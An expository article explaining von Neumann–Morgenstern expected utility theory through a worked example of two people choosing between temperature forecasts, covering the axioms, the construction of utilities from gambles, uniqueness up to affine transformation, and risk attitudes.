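# Utility functions as measures of preference over probability distributions of outcomes

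## Outcomes, forecasts and preferences between them

A utility function assigns numbers to options, with higher numbers for the options an agent prefers. In decision theory, an agent is anyone who can deliberate and act, usually a single person. The options may be definite, such as a day at 15 °C, or uncertain, such as a day with an even chance of 10 °C or 20 °C. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theory of utility that covers both. They started with preferences between uncertain options and used them to derive numbers for definite outcomes.

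A score can rank definite outcomes correctly and still leave every interesting choice under uncertainty open. This is why the uncertainty comes in from the start, although it may seem more natural to score the definite outcomes first and add the uncertainty afterwards. A very small example shows the problem.

Ada and Ben care about tomorrow's temperature, which will be 10, 15 or 20 °C. Nothing else about the day depends on the temperature. Both prefer 20 °C to 15 °C and 15 °C to 10 °C. Each of the three temperatures is an *outcome*, one definite way things may turn out.

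### Forecasts, averages and mixtures

A *forecast* is a list of possible temperatures with a probability for each. Mathematicians call such a list a probability distribution, and decision theorists call it a lottery or a prospect, even when no bet is involved. *Decisions and Market*, a set of lecture slides by Vartiainen, requires only that no probability is negative and that the probabilities sum to 1.

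The *steady forecast* is 15 °C for certain. The *mixed forecast* is 50% 10 °C and 50% 20 °C. If we list the probabilities of 10, 15 and 20 °C in that order, the steady forecast is (0, 1, 0) and the mixed forecast is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The two forecasts have no temperature in common, but as the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* points out, any two lotteries can be put on the same list of outcomes by adding the missing ones with probability 0. Comparing forecasts therefore always means comparing distributions over one fixed set of temperatures. The steady forecast is a *certain forecast*, meaning one that gives a single outcome probability 1. There are three of these, one for each temperature.

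Ada and Ben both accept the stated probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* treats a probability as a frequency in a long run of cases, while Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) treats it as a particular person's degree of confidence. The example works with either interpretation, provided Ada and Ben use the same numbers. If they then disagree about which forecast is better, they can't be disagreeing about how likely each kind of weather is.

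A *weighted average* multiplies each number on a list by its weight and adds up the results. With the probabilities as weights, the average temperature of the mixed forecast is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 °C. The steady forecast has the same average, although the mixed forecast gives 15 °C a probability of zero. For the forecast (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the average is 2 + 4.5 + 10 = 16.5 °C.

A *mixture* of two forecasts is a weighted average of their probabilities, and is itself a forecast. Suppose a fair coin decides whether tomorrow follows the steady or the mixed forecast. The chance of 10 °C is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the chance of 15 °C is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the chance of 20 °C is 0.25, so the mixture is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). In symbols, if p and q are forecasts and λ is a number between 0 and 1, the mixture λp + (1 − λ)q gives each temperature λ times its probability under p plus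 (1 − λ) times its probability under q.

Mixing forecasts is different from averaging temperatures. An even mixture of "10 °C for certain" and "20 °C for certain" is a forecast with a 50% chance of each temperature, whereas averaging the temperatures gives 15 °C for certain. Most of what follows depends on this distinction.

In the coin example, treating the coin and the weather together as the single forecast (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) also assumes that Ada and Ben care only about the final chances, not about how many stages of chance produce them. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2* lists this as a separate condition and nicknames it "no fun gambling". Someone who enjoyed the coin toss for its own sake would violate it.

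### Preference and ordinal scores

Preference is a comparative attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from *weak preference*. Ada weakly prefers one option to another if she considers it at least as good. She strictly prefers it if she weakly prefers it to the other but does not weakly prefer the other to it. She is *indifferent* if she weakly prefers each to the other. Below, "preference" without an adjective means strict preference.

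The theory of scores assumes two conditions on weak preference. *Completeness* requires that for any two options, the agent weakly prefers one to the other, or each to the other. *Transitivity* requires that if Ada finds 20 °C at least as good as 15 °C, and 15 °C at least as good as 10 °C, she finds 20 °C at least as good as 10 °C. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone whose preferences ran in a circle would pay for a series of trades that left them with what they had at the start and less money.

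Both conditions are stronger than they look. Fishburn takes strict preference as basic and defines indifference as its absence. He notes that a person may lack a strict preference because they see no real difference, are unsure, or find the two things impossible to compare. Indifference in this wide sense need not be transitive. In his example, someone thinks $1000 is about the best allocation of funds. They prefer $955 to $950, but have no sure preference between $950 and $1080, or between $955 and $1080. No assignment of numbers can represent this pattern if equal numbers mean indifference, because $950 and $955 would both need the same number as $1080, and therefore the same number as each other. Ada and Ben have clear preferences among three well-separated temperatures, so the problem doesn't arise for them.

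An *ordinal score* assigns numbers to outcomes so that one outcome has a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it, and equal numbers mark indifference. If the agent's preferences over a finite list are complete and transitive, we can score each outcome by counting how many others the agent likes less, which gives 0 for 10 °C, 1 for 15 °C and 2 for 20 °C. Transitivity ensures that preferred outcomes get higher counts. If Ada prefers x to y, then she also prefers x to everything she likes less than y, and y itself adds one more to x's count.

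Fishburn's proof extends this to infinite lists that one can run through one item at a time. Each new outcome gets a number above all the earlier ones, below them all, or in the gap between its two nearest neighbours, and a gap between two different numbers always has a fraction in it. The method fails for a continuous range, such as every temperature between 10 °C and 20 °C, because no list runs through such a range. The economist Gerard Debreu covered this case in 1954: preferences over the range have a continuous ordinal score if they are complete, transitive and *continuous*, which roughly means that a small enough change in two options never reverses a strict preference between them. (*Existence of an order-preserving function on normally preordered spaces* presents a closely related theorem by Eilenberg as a consequence of a more general result.)

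Without continuity, preferences can be complete and transitive and still have no score that represents them. One example is a person who ranks days by temperature and uses hours of sunshine only to break ties. Each temperature would need its own stretch of the number line, from the cloudiest day at that temperature to the sunniest, and no two stretches could overlap. The line doesn't have room for a separate stretch for every possible temperature.

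An ordinal score is enough for choosing between definite outcomes. If Ada could pick tomorrow's temperature from a menu of three, she would take the one with the highest number. Changing her numbers from 0, 1 and 2 to −40, 3 and 1000 would not affect her choice, and neither would any other change that kept their order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this to the early theory of heat, when people could feel that one body was warmer than another but could not express by how much. They argued that preferences among definite outcomes likewise show only which of two utilities is greater.

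### What the ranking of temperatures leaves open

Ada chooses the steady forecast and Ben chooses the mixed one. Neither has misread a probability or gone against the ranking of temperatures that they share.

Neither the average temperature nor the ranking of outcomes can account for the difference. The average is 15 °C for both forecasts, so an agent who cared about nothing else would be indifferent. The ranking does settle some comparisons between forecasts with hardly any further assumption. For anyone who likes warmth, a 90% chance of 20 °C with a 10% chance of 10 °C is better than a 40% chance of 20 °C with a 60% chance of 10 °C, because moving probability from the cold outcome to the warm one turns the second forecast into the first. No such move leads from the steady forecast to the mixed one or back, because the mixed forecast has the better chance of 20 °C (50% against 0%) and the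 steady forecast has the better chance of at least 15 °C (100% against 50%).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took it as clear that someone who prefers A to both B and C also prefers A to an even chance of B or C. But if A lies between B and C in the person's ranking, the choice between A and the even chance is, in their words, "fundamentally new information". In their example, a drinker likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk. That ranking doesn't determine whether the drinker would rather have a cup of coffee or a glass with an even chance of holding tea or milk.

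One can fit both the ranking of temperatures and the choices between forecasts by giving each temperature a number u, its *outcome utility*, and averaging u over each forecast with the probabilities as weights. This average is the forecast's *expected utility*. For both people, let u be 0 for 10 °C and 1 for 20 °C, and let u(15) be 0.7 for Ada and 0.3 for Ben. The last row of the table cubes each of Ada's numbers.

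| Numbers used | 10 °C | 15 °C | 20 °C | Steady forecast | Mixed forecast | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | steady |
| Ben's | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | mixed |
| Ada's, cubed | 0 | 0.343 | 1 | 0.343 | 0.5 | mixed |

Cubing preserves order, so 0, 0.343 and 1 and the original 0, 0.7 and 1 are equally correct ordinal scores for the three temperatures. Yet the averages now favour the mixed forecast, which Ada does not want. (Squaring would also have done this, with averages of 0.49 for the steady forecast and 0.5 for the mixed one.) So if Ada's numbers represent only the order of her preferences, averaging them is meaningless, because the answer depends on which of many equally good sets of numbers is used. With the ends at 0 and 1, any number strictly between them is an acceptable ordinal score for 15 °C, and the averages favour the steady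 forecast if that score is above 0.5 and the mixed one if it is below.

The effect of cubing depends on whether it happens before or after averaging. Ada's original averages were 0.7 for the steady forecast and 0.5 for the mixed one. Cubing them gives 0.343 and 0.125, so the steady forecast still comes out ahead. An order-preserving change preserves the ranking when the numbers already belong to whole forecasts and are used only to rank them. But it can change the ranking if the numbers have yet to be averaged, because an average depends on their spacing as well as their order, and cubing changes the spacing.

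This can also happen with changes to the scores other than cubing, and when neither forecast is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of two options with scores 2 and 4 to an even chance of two options with scores 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the top score from 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second forecast now has the higher average.

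Short explanations of utility often start with numbers on outcomes and average them straight away, which hides the question of where the numbers come from. Arbital's *Utility function*, an entry on an explanatory website, gives no ice cream 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8, and concludes that the agent prefers vanilla for certain (5) to an even chance of chocolate or nothing (4). Changing vanilla's value to 3 would keep the order of the flavours but reverse the conclusion, so the 5 must already contain some information about gambles. The entry isn't wrong, since it treats the relative size of the intervals as the real content of the numbers, but it doesn't derive those intervals from anything. The slides from the University of Toronto directly raise the question of where the values for outcomes come from and what they mean.

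### Preferences over temperatures as a special case

The alternative is to start with preferences between forecasts. If Ada can rank every forecast over the three temperatures, that ranking includes her ranking of the temperatures themselves, because some forecasts give a single temperature for certain. She prefers 20 °C for certain to 15 °C for certain, and 15 °C for certain to 10 °C for certain. The Toronto slides accordingly treat outcomes as "just trivial lotteries".

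A person's ranking of temperatures does not determine their ranking of forecasts. Ada and Ben rank the three certain forecasts the same way but disagree about the steady and mixed forecasts, so no rule could derive both of their rankings of forecasts from their shared ranking of temperatures alone. The forecasts over three temperatures can be drawn as the points of a triangle whose corners are the three certain forecasts. The mixed forecast is the midpoint of the side that joins the 10 °C corner to the 20 °C corner. Someone who knows how Ada ranks the temperatures knows how she ranks the three corners, but very little about how she ranks the other points.

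Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined preference over forecasts and deduced the preferences over outcomes. When Ada has to decide before the weather arrives, she chooses between forecasts, although what she will feel tomorrow is the temperature. The HET Website makes the same point about food (we eat apples, not probabilities) and accepts that the only reason to prefer one lottery to another lies in the outcomes it may lead to. That doesn't mean a theory has to begin with preferences over outcomes.

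This calls for a second kind of number. The *forecast value* U is a number for a whole forecast, higher for forecasts that the agent prefers. The lower-case u applies to single temperatures and the capital U to distributions over them. At this stage U is only an ordinal score whose domain happens to be forecasts, which is why cubing it did no damage. Expected utility is one possible form for U, in which the value of a forecast p is

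U(p) = p(10) × u(10) + p(15) × u(15) + p(20) × u(20).

So far this formula is an assumption, and an agent's preferences can fail to fit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the core principle of expected utility theory concerns how the utilities of gambles relate to the utilities of their consequences. Ada's 0.7 and Ben's 0.3 reproduce their choices between two forecasts, which is weak evidence that averaging works for all other forecasts. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that averaging works for any agent whose preferences between forecasts are complete and transitive and meet certain further conditions.

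Someone who judged each forecast by its coldest possible temperature, for instance, would rank the three temperatures just as Ada and Ben do. This person would prefer the steady forecast to the mixed one, and even to a 99.9% chance of 20 °C with a 0.1% chance of 10 °C. The same would be true for any smaller chance of 10 °C, as long as 10 °C remained possible. With u(10) = 0 and u(20) = 1, average utility could match all of these choices only if u(15) were at least 1, which would make 15 °C at least as good as 20 °C.

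## How a utility function is built from choices between forecasts

Averages of outcome utilities can match the choices of Ada and Ben, but not those of someone who judges each forecast by its coldest temperature. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such averages can match an agent's preferences between forecasts exactly when those preferences meet a short list of conditions, called *axioms*. If they do, we can find a utility for each temperature by asking the agent a few questions, and the averages of these utilities will rank every other forecast as the agent would.

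### The axioms and the theorem

Let p, q and r be any forecasts over 10, 15 and 20 °C. We write p ≽ q if Ada weakly prefers p to q, p ≻ q if she strictly prefers it, and p ~ q if she is indifferent. Modern statements of the theorem usually have four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- *Transitivity*: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- *Continuity*: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then there is a number λ from 0 to 1 such that λp + (1 − λ)r ~ q.
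- *Independence*: for any number α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

Ordinal scores already needed completeness and transitivity, but here both axioms apply to all forecasts, not just to three temperatures. Ada must be able to compare (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with (0.25, 0.15, 0.6), and any other pair of the infinitely many forecasts. *Preferences and Utility*, a textbook chapter, defends completeness on the ground that an agent has to act, and by acting at least implicitly prefers one outcome to another. This shows that Ada will pick a forecast, but she might do so without any view about which is better. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also had doubts about completeness. They thought a theory could do without it, but utility would then be a vector (a list of several numbers) instead of a single number.

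Ada prefers 20 °C to 15 °C and 15 °C to 10 °C, so continuity requires some chance of 20 °C, with 10 °C otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as 15 °C for certain. Someone who ranks forecasts by their chance of 10 °C, the lower the better, and uses the chance of 20 °C only to break ties violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms. This person would take 15 °C for certain over any gamble that includes 10 °C, however unlikely, but would take 20 °C for certain over 15 °C for certain, so no chance of 20 °C makes them indifferent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered continuity plausible because one can make the influence of even a very desirable event as weak as one likes by making the event improbable enough.

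To illustrate independence, suppose a fair coin will give Ada 20 °C if it lands heads and the forecast of her choice if it lands tails. If she chooses the steady forecast, her overall forecast is (0, 0.5, 0.5), and if she chooses the mixed forecast, it is (0.25, 0, 0.75). Because Ada prefers the steady forecast to the mixed one, independence requires her to prefer (0, 0.5, 0.5). Ben prefers the mixed forecast, so it requires him to prefer (0.25, 0, 0.75). The proportion α has to be above 0 because at α = 0 both mixtures are r, so comparing them gives no information about p and q.

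*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives an intuitive argument for the independence axiom. Suppose the coin has landed but Ada hasn't seen it. If it landed heads, her choice makes no difference. If it landed tails, she gets the forecast she chose, and she prefers the steady one. So it seems reasonable for her to choose the steady forecast before she sees the coin. Independence is still the most disputed of the four axioms.

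The theorem can now be stated exactly. An agent's preferences between forecasts satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that for all forecasts p and q

p ≽ q if and only if U(p) ≥ U(q),

where U(p) is the expected utility of p, or Σ p(x)u(x) for short, with x running through the list of temperatures.

The second part of the theorem is about uniqueness. Another function v represents the same preferences by its averages if and only if v = au + b for some numbers a > 0 and b.

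The four axioms differ slightly from those in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, calls it a curious historical fact that the book does not explicitly state independence, the axiom that later caused the most argument. He credits Marschak, and Herstein and Milnor, with first deriving the formula from explicit axioms on preferences, in the early 1950s. Part of the independence axiom is implicit in von Neumann and Morgenstern's notation, because they applied the mixing operation to "abstract utilities" and not to forecasts. Two equally good forecasts have the same abstract utility, so mixing either of them with a third forecast automatically gives equally good results.

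### Ada's number for 15 °C

To construct u for Ada, we first set u(10) = 0 and u(20) = 1. We could choose any two numbers, as long as the better temperature gets the higher one. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a philosophy textbook, compares this step to marking the freezing point of water as 0 and the boiling point as 100 on a thermometer.

We then offer Ada a choice between 15 °C for certain and a gamble with a chance s of 20 °C and a chance 1 − s of 10 °C. At s = 0.5 the gamble is the mixed forecast, and she prefers 15 °C. At s = 0.9 she prefers the gamble. She still prefers 15 °C at 0.6 and the gamble at 0.8, but at 0.7 she finds them equally good. The expected utility of the gamble is s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s, and equally good forecasts must have equal expected utilities, so u(15) must be 0.7 if expected utility is to represent her preferences. Ben answers the same questions and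 is indifferent at 0.3.

The search will find a switching point under fairly weak conditions. *Preferences and Utility* proves that one exists if Ada's preferences are complete and transitive and she always prefers a larger chance of 20 °C to a smaller one. She prefers 15 °C for certain when the chance of 20 °C is below this point, and the gamble when it is above. If her preferences are also continuous, she is indifferent at the point itself. A real person might hesitate at any chance between 0.65 and 0.75. Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted that people act in "considerable haziness" about their own utilities, but replied that people are just as hazy about light and heat, which physicists had to measure anyway.

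Bonanno (2015), in a game theory textbook, points out that none of these questions contains the word "utility". It would make no sense to ask Ada for her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, but she can understand a choice between 15 °C and a gamble. He calculates that an agent facing m outcomes has to answer at most m − 1 questions, one to rank the outcomes and one to find the point of indifference for each outcome between the best and the worst. Ada has to answer two, but she would have to answer ten if the forecasts covered every whole degree from 10 to 20 °C.

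The method also works for outcomes outside the original range. Suppose the forecasts could include 25 °C, which Ada likes even better than 20 °C. We look for a gamble between 25 °C and 10 °C that she finds as good as 20 °C for certain. If she is indifferent at an 80% chance of 25 °C, then 1 = 0.8 × u(25) + 0.2 × 0, so u(25) = 1.25. For a colder temperature, such as 5 °C, we look for a gamble between 20 °C and 5 °C that she finds as good as 10 °C for certain. If she needs a 20% chance of 20 °C, then 0 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × u(5), so u(5) = −0.25. The negative utility means only that she likes 5 °C less than 10 °C, whose utility we arbitrarily set to 0.

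With u(15) in hand, we can value forecasts about which Ada has told us nothing. Take a forecast with a 30% chance of 10 °C, a 50% chance of 15 °C and a 20% chance of 20 °C. Its value for Ada is

U(0.3, 0.5, 0.2) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.55.

The mixed forecast has a value of 0.5, so Ada should prefer the new forecast, although its average temperature is only 14.5 °C, compared with 15 °C for the mixed forecast. For Ben, the new forecast has a value of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.35, so he should prefer the mixed one.

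This method seems circular, because we use expected utility to find the utilities and then use the utilities to calculate expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* answers that we are applying the principle backwards, working from an agent's choices to her desires instead of from her desires to what she should choose. Any measurement of something we can't observe directly relies on some assumption about how it relates to things we can. The method can also fail. After Ada answers about 15 °C, we can still offer her a choice between the new forecast and the mixed one. If she takes the mixed one, her preferences violate at least one of the axioms, and no value of u(15) will represent them all.

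Von Neumann and Morgenstern raised the same worry, asking whether they had begged the question. They answered that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". The definition alone doesn't guarantee that such a thing exists, but the theorem shows that it does for every agent who satisfies the axioms. The idea of using gambles to measure utility predates their work. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more about an agent's utilities than just their order.

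Sometimes knowing that u exists is enough to predict a choice, even if we don't know any of its values. In an example adapted from Bonanno, Ada prefers a forecast with a 25% chance of 15 °C and a 75% chance of 20 °C to one with a 20% chance of 10 °C and an 80% chance of 20 °C. Let a, b and c be her utilities for 10, 15 and 20 °C. Her preference means that 0.25b + 0.75c > 0.2a + 0.8c. Subtracting 0.75c from both sides and multiplying by 4 gives b > 0.8a + 0.2c. So she must also prefer 15 °C for certain to an 80% chance of 10 °C and a 20% chance of 20 °C.

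### Why the averages match the preferences

The construction gives us numbers, but we still need a proof that their averages rank all forecasts correctly. The proof replaces every forecast with an equally good gamble between the best and the worst temperature. The better of two such gambles is the one with the larger chance of the best temperature. Let G(s) be the gamble with a chance s of 20 °C and a chance 1 − s of 10 °C. For the forecast (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), the steps are as follows.

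1. Find the best and the worst temperature. Completeness and transitivity ensure that any finite list of outcomes has both. Here they are 20 °C and 10 °C. (If Ada were indifferent between all the temperatures, we could give them all the same number and stop.)
2. Find the equivalent gamble for each temperature. By continuity, each temperature has one. For Ada, 10 °C is as good as G(0), 15 °C is as good as G(0.7), and 20 °C is as good as G(1).
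3. Replace 15 °C by its equivalent gamble. The forecast (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) is an even mixture of 15 °C for certain and the forecast (0.6, 0, 0.4). Since Ada finds 15 °C exactly as good as G(0.7), independence implies that she finds an even mixture of G(0.7) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) exactly as good as the original forecast.
4. Reduce the result to a single gamble. The chance of 20 °C is now 0.2 from the original forecast plus 0.5 × 0.7 from the replacement, which makes 0.55. The chance of 10 °C is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. So the forecast is as good as G(0.55).
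5. Compare the chances of 20 °C. The mixed forecast is G(0.5) already. Ada prefers G(0.55) to G(0.5), so by transitivity she prefers the new forecast to the mixed one.

If there are more temperatures between the best and the worst, we repeat the replacement for each of them. By transitivity, the last forecast is as good as the first. When the worst temperature has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the chance of the best temperature in the last forecast is Σ p(x)u(x), the expected utility of the first. Ada's forecast has an expected utility of 0.55, so she finds it as good as a gamble with a 0.55 chance of 20 °C and a 0.45 chance of 10 °C.

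The last step assumed that Ada prefers the gamble with the larger chance of 20 °C. Bonanno makes this a separate axiom, *monotonicity*, because his version of independence only allows replacing an outcome with an equally good gamble. The stronger version of independence above already implies monotonicity. The proof for G(0.55) and G(0.5) starts from Ada's preference for 20 °C over 10 °C. Mixing each with 10 °C for certain, weighted 0.45, turns the first into G(0.55) and leaves the second unchanged, so by independence she prefers G(0.55) to 10 °C for certain. Mixing each of these two with G(0.55), weighted 10/11, leaves the first unchanged and gives the second a 10/11 × 0.55 = 0.5 chance of 20 °C, which makes it G(0.5). By independence again, she prefers G(0.55) to G(0.5). The same argument works for any two chances.

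Step 4 needs the "no fun gambling" condition, which some textbooks list as an axiom called *reduction of compound lotteries*. As Mongin notes, the axiom holds automatically if a forecast is defined as a list of probabilities, because then the two-stage gamble and the reduced one are the same object. But that only moves the assumption into the definition of a forecast. Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept it as an axiom and thought it came closer than their other axioms to excluding pleasure in gambling itself. They considered it acceptable unless economists adopted a much more refined psychology.

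According to Mongin, completeness, transitivity and continuity ensure that some numerical function on forecasts represents the preferences. Independence makes this function an average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

So far the proof runs from the axioms to the averages. The other direction is shorter. Suppose an agent ranks forecasts by Σ p(x)u(x). Any two averages are comparable, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so the preferences are complete and transitive. If one mixes a better forecast with a worse one, the average moves smoothly from one value to the other as the proportion changes. It therefore passes through every value in between, which gives continuity. For independence, the average of a mixture is

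U(αp + (1 − α)r) = αU(p) + (1 − α)U(r).

When we compare this with the same mixture of q and r, the term (1 − α)U(r) cancels, leaving a comparison between U(p) and U(q). *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), a computer-checkable formalisation of the theorem, shows that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient. Anyone who thinks an agent may reasonably rank forecasts in a way that no average of utilities matches must therefore reject at least one of the four axioms.

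### Utility scales and thermometers

Ada's utilities are 0, 0.7 and 1 only because we chose 0 and 1 as the lowest and highest values. Choosing different values would give her different utilities, and the uniqueness part of the theorem specifies which ones are possible.

Let v = au + b, with a greater than 0. The average of v over a forecast p is Σ p(x)(au(x) + b). The probabilities sum to 1, so this equals aU(p) + b, where U(p) is the average of u over p. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant do not change the order of the forecasts, so v represents Ada's preferences just as well as u does.

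Now suppose that v is any function whose averages represent Ada's preferences. She finds 15 °C exactly as good as a 70% chance of 20 °C with a 30% chance of 10 °C, so v must satisfy

v(15) = 0.7 × v(20) + 0.3 × v(10) = v(10) + 0.7 × (v(20) − v(10)).

Let b = v(10) and a = v(20) − v(10), which is positive because Ada prefers 20 °C. Then v(10) = 0 × a + b, v(15) = 0.7a + b and v(20) = 1 × a + b. In all three cases v = au + b, and the same calculation works for any other temperature. So once we choose numbers for 10 °C and 20 °C, Ada's preferences determine the number for 15 °C.

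Bonanno proves the same result by contradiction. He first rescales both functions so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose they still differed at 15 °C, where one gave 0.7 and the other 0.6. Under the first function, Ada would be indifferent between 15 °C and a 70% chance of 20 °C, but under the second she would prefer the gamble, so the two functions could not both represent her preferences.

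Mathematicians call a change of the form au + b, where a > 0, a *positive affine transformation* (von Neumann and Morgenstern say "linear"). Cubing is not such a change. It leaves Ada's 0 and 1 where they are but lowers her utility for 15 °C from 0.7 to 0.343. The cubed numbers therefore describe someone who is indifferent between a certain 15 °C and a forecast with a 34.3% chance of 20 °C, whereas Ada is indifferent when that chance is 70%.

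Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way, since the Fahrenheit number is 32 plus 1.8 times the Celsius number. The table gives the three temperatures on both scales, and Ada's utilities on the original scale and on a scale from 50 to 60.

| Scale | Cold | Middle | Warm | Warm ÷ middle | (Middle − cold) ÷ (warm − middle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 10 | 15 | 20 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Fahrenheit | 50 | 59 | 68 | 1.15 | 1 |
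| Ada's u | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.43 | 2.33 |
| Ada's u × 10 + 50 | 50 | 57 | 60 | 1.05 | 2.33 |

Calling 20 °C "twice as hot" as 10 °C makes no sense, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 on the Fahrenheit scale. Likewise, it makes no sense to say that 20 °C has 1.43 times as much utility for Ada as 15 °C. Adding a constant to every utility changes such ratios, but the constant cancels out when we subtract one utility from another. Multiplying every utility by a constant changes all differences by the same factor, so the ratio of two differences is the same on every permissible scale. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls scales with a conventional zero and a conventional unit *interval scales*. On a *ratio scale*, such as length, only the unit is conventional, so an arm four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches.

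For Ada, the ratio of differences is 0.7 to 0.3, the odds at which she is indifferent between the gamble and 15 °C. This ratio describes her choices between forecasts, and it may or may not also measure how much better she finds one temperature than another.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared their result to the measurement of temperature. Thermometers replaced a mere ordering of warmer and colder with a scale on which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, and thermodynamics later fixed an absolute zero. Their theorem likewise gave utility a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, but they did not try to find an absolute zero for it. The economist Vilfredo Pareto had already noticed that knowing when two differences in utility are equal would be enough to determine such a scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern objected that no reproducible observation shows such an equality. They used mixtures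 of events with given probabilities instead, because these narrow the choice of scales just as much and people can say which of two mixtures they prefer.

Because the choice of scale is free, we also can't use these numbers to compare how much two people like an outcome. Ada's u(15) is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.3, but it doesn't follow that Ada likes 15 °C more than Ben does. We could multiply all of Ben's numbers by 10, giving him 0, 3 and 10, without changing his preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that their theory implies nothing about comparisons between individuals. We can say that Ada gives up a guaranteed 15 °C only if the chance of 20 °C is above 70%, while Ben does so for any chance above 30%.

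### Two functions with one name

Writers call both u and U "the utility function", but they are different functions. We need only three numbers to write down u for Ada, while U has a value for each of infinitely many forecasts. The difference is easy to overlook because the two agree when a forecast makes one outcome certain, since the average of a single number is that number. For example, the steady forecast has the value 0.7, which is u(15).

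The names vary between textbooks. Bonanno calls the function on outcomes the "von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function" and writes it as U. *Η συνάρτηση χρησιμότητας von Neumann Morgenstern*, a set of Greek lecture notes, uses that name for the average and mentions "Bernoulli utility function" as a name for u. This second name refers to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 valued gambles by averaging the logarithm of the money they might bring. EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* likewise contrasts Bernoulli's utility function over wealth with von Neumann and Morgenstern's function over lotteries. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh use u for both functions and define it on lotteries, as does *Preferences and Utility*. This is consistent because outcomes are a special case of lotteries, but readers have to check what is inside the brackets to see which is meant. In von Neumann and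 Morgenstern's own axioms, u stands for one of the things that the agent ranks, and v(u) is the number assigned to it.

The difference between u and U matters most when we want to change the numbers. Applying any increasing function to Ada's forecast values, such as cubing them, keeps her ranking of forecasts. But after cubing, a forecast's value is generally no longer the average of its outcomes' values. Let W(p) be the cube of U(p). W gives 10 °C and 20 °C the values 0 and 1, which average 0.5 over the mixed forecast, but it gives the mixed forecast itself 0.125.

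W is not *linear*. A function U on forecasts is linear if U(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λU(p) + (1 − λ)U(q) for any forecasts p and q and any λ between 0 and 1. *Expected Utility Theory*, a set of course notes with the same title as Mongin's article, gives the general result that a function on forecasts is an expected utility exactly when it is linear. The calculation for mixtures that we used to derive independence shows that every expected utility is linear. The converse holds because every forecast is a mixture of forecasts that each give one temperature with certainty. If U is linear, its value for the forecast (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) must be 0.3 times its value for a certain 10 °C, plus 0.5 times its value for a certain 15 °C, plus 0.2 times its value for a certain 20 °C. If we call these three values u(10), u(15) and u(20), U is their average weighted by the probabilities.

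We can see this in the triangle of forecasts, whose corners are the three certain forecasts. The forecasts that Ada finds equally good lie on straight, parallel lines, as Mongin describes for agents who satisfy the axioms. The line from the 15 °C corner meets the opposite side at G(0.7), seven tenths of the way from the 10 °C corner to the 20 °C corner. Ben's lines are also straight and parallel, but his line from the 15 °C corner meets the opposite side at G(0.3). Cubing U changes the numbers on the lines but doesn't move them, while cubing u tilts them.

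## How the utility function expresses an attitude toward uncertainty

Ada is more cautious than Ben when she chooses between forecasts. Economists call an agent *risk averse* if, for every forecast, the agent weakly prefers its average temperature for certain to the forecast itself. An agent who always weakly prefers the forecast is *risk seeking*, and one who is always indifferent is *risk neutral*. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (De Giorgi and Mahmoud, 2016) defines all three with weak preference, so a risk-neutral agent counts as both risk averse and risk seeking. Many agents are none of these, because they prefer the average in some cases and the forecast in others.

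### Certainty equivalents

The average of a forecast over 10, 15 and 20 °C is often a temperature in between, such as 16.5 °C, so we need utilities for those temperatures too. We could ask Ada more questions to find them, but for now suppose that u runs in straight lines between the three values we have. Ada's u then rises by 0.14 per degree from 10 to 15 °C and by 0.06 from 15 to 20 °C. Ben's rises by 0.06 per degree up to 15 °C and by 0.14 after that.

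A *certainty equivalent* of a forecast is a definite temperature that the agent finds exactly as good as the forecast. The mixed forecast has the value 0.5 for both people. Ada's u reaches 0.5 at 10 + 0.5/0.14, or about 13.6 °C, and Ben's reaches it at 15 + 0.2/0.14, or about 16.4 °C. So Ada would swap the mixed forecast for a guaranteed 14 °C, even though the forecast's average is 15 °C, while Ben would refuse even a guaranteed 16 °C.

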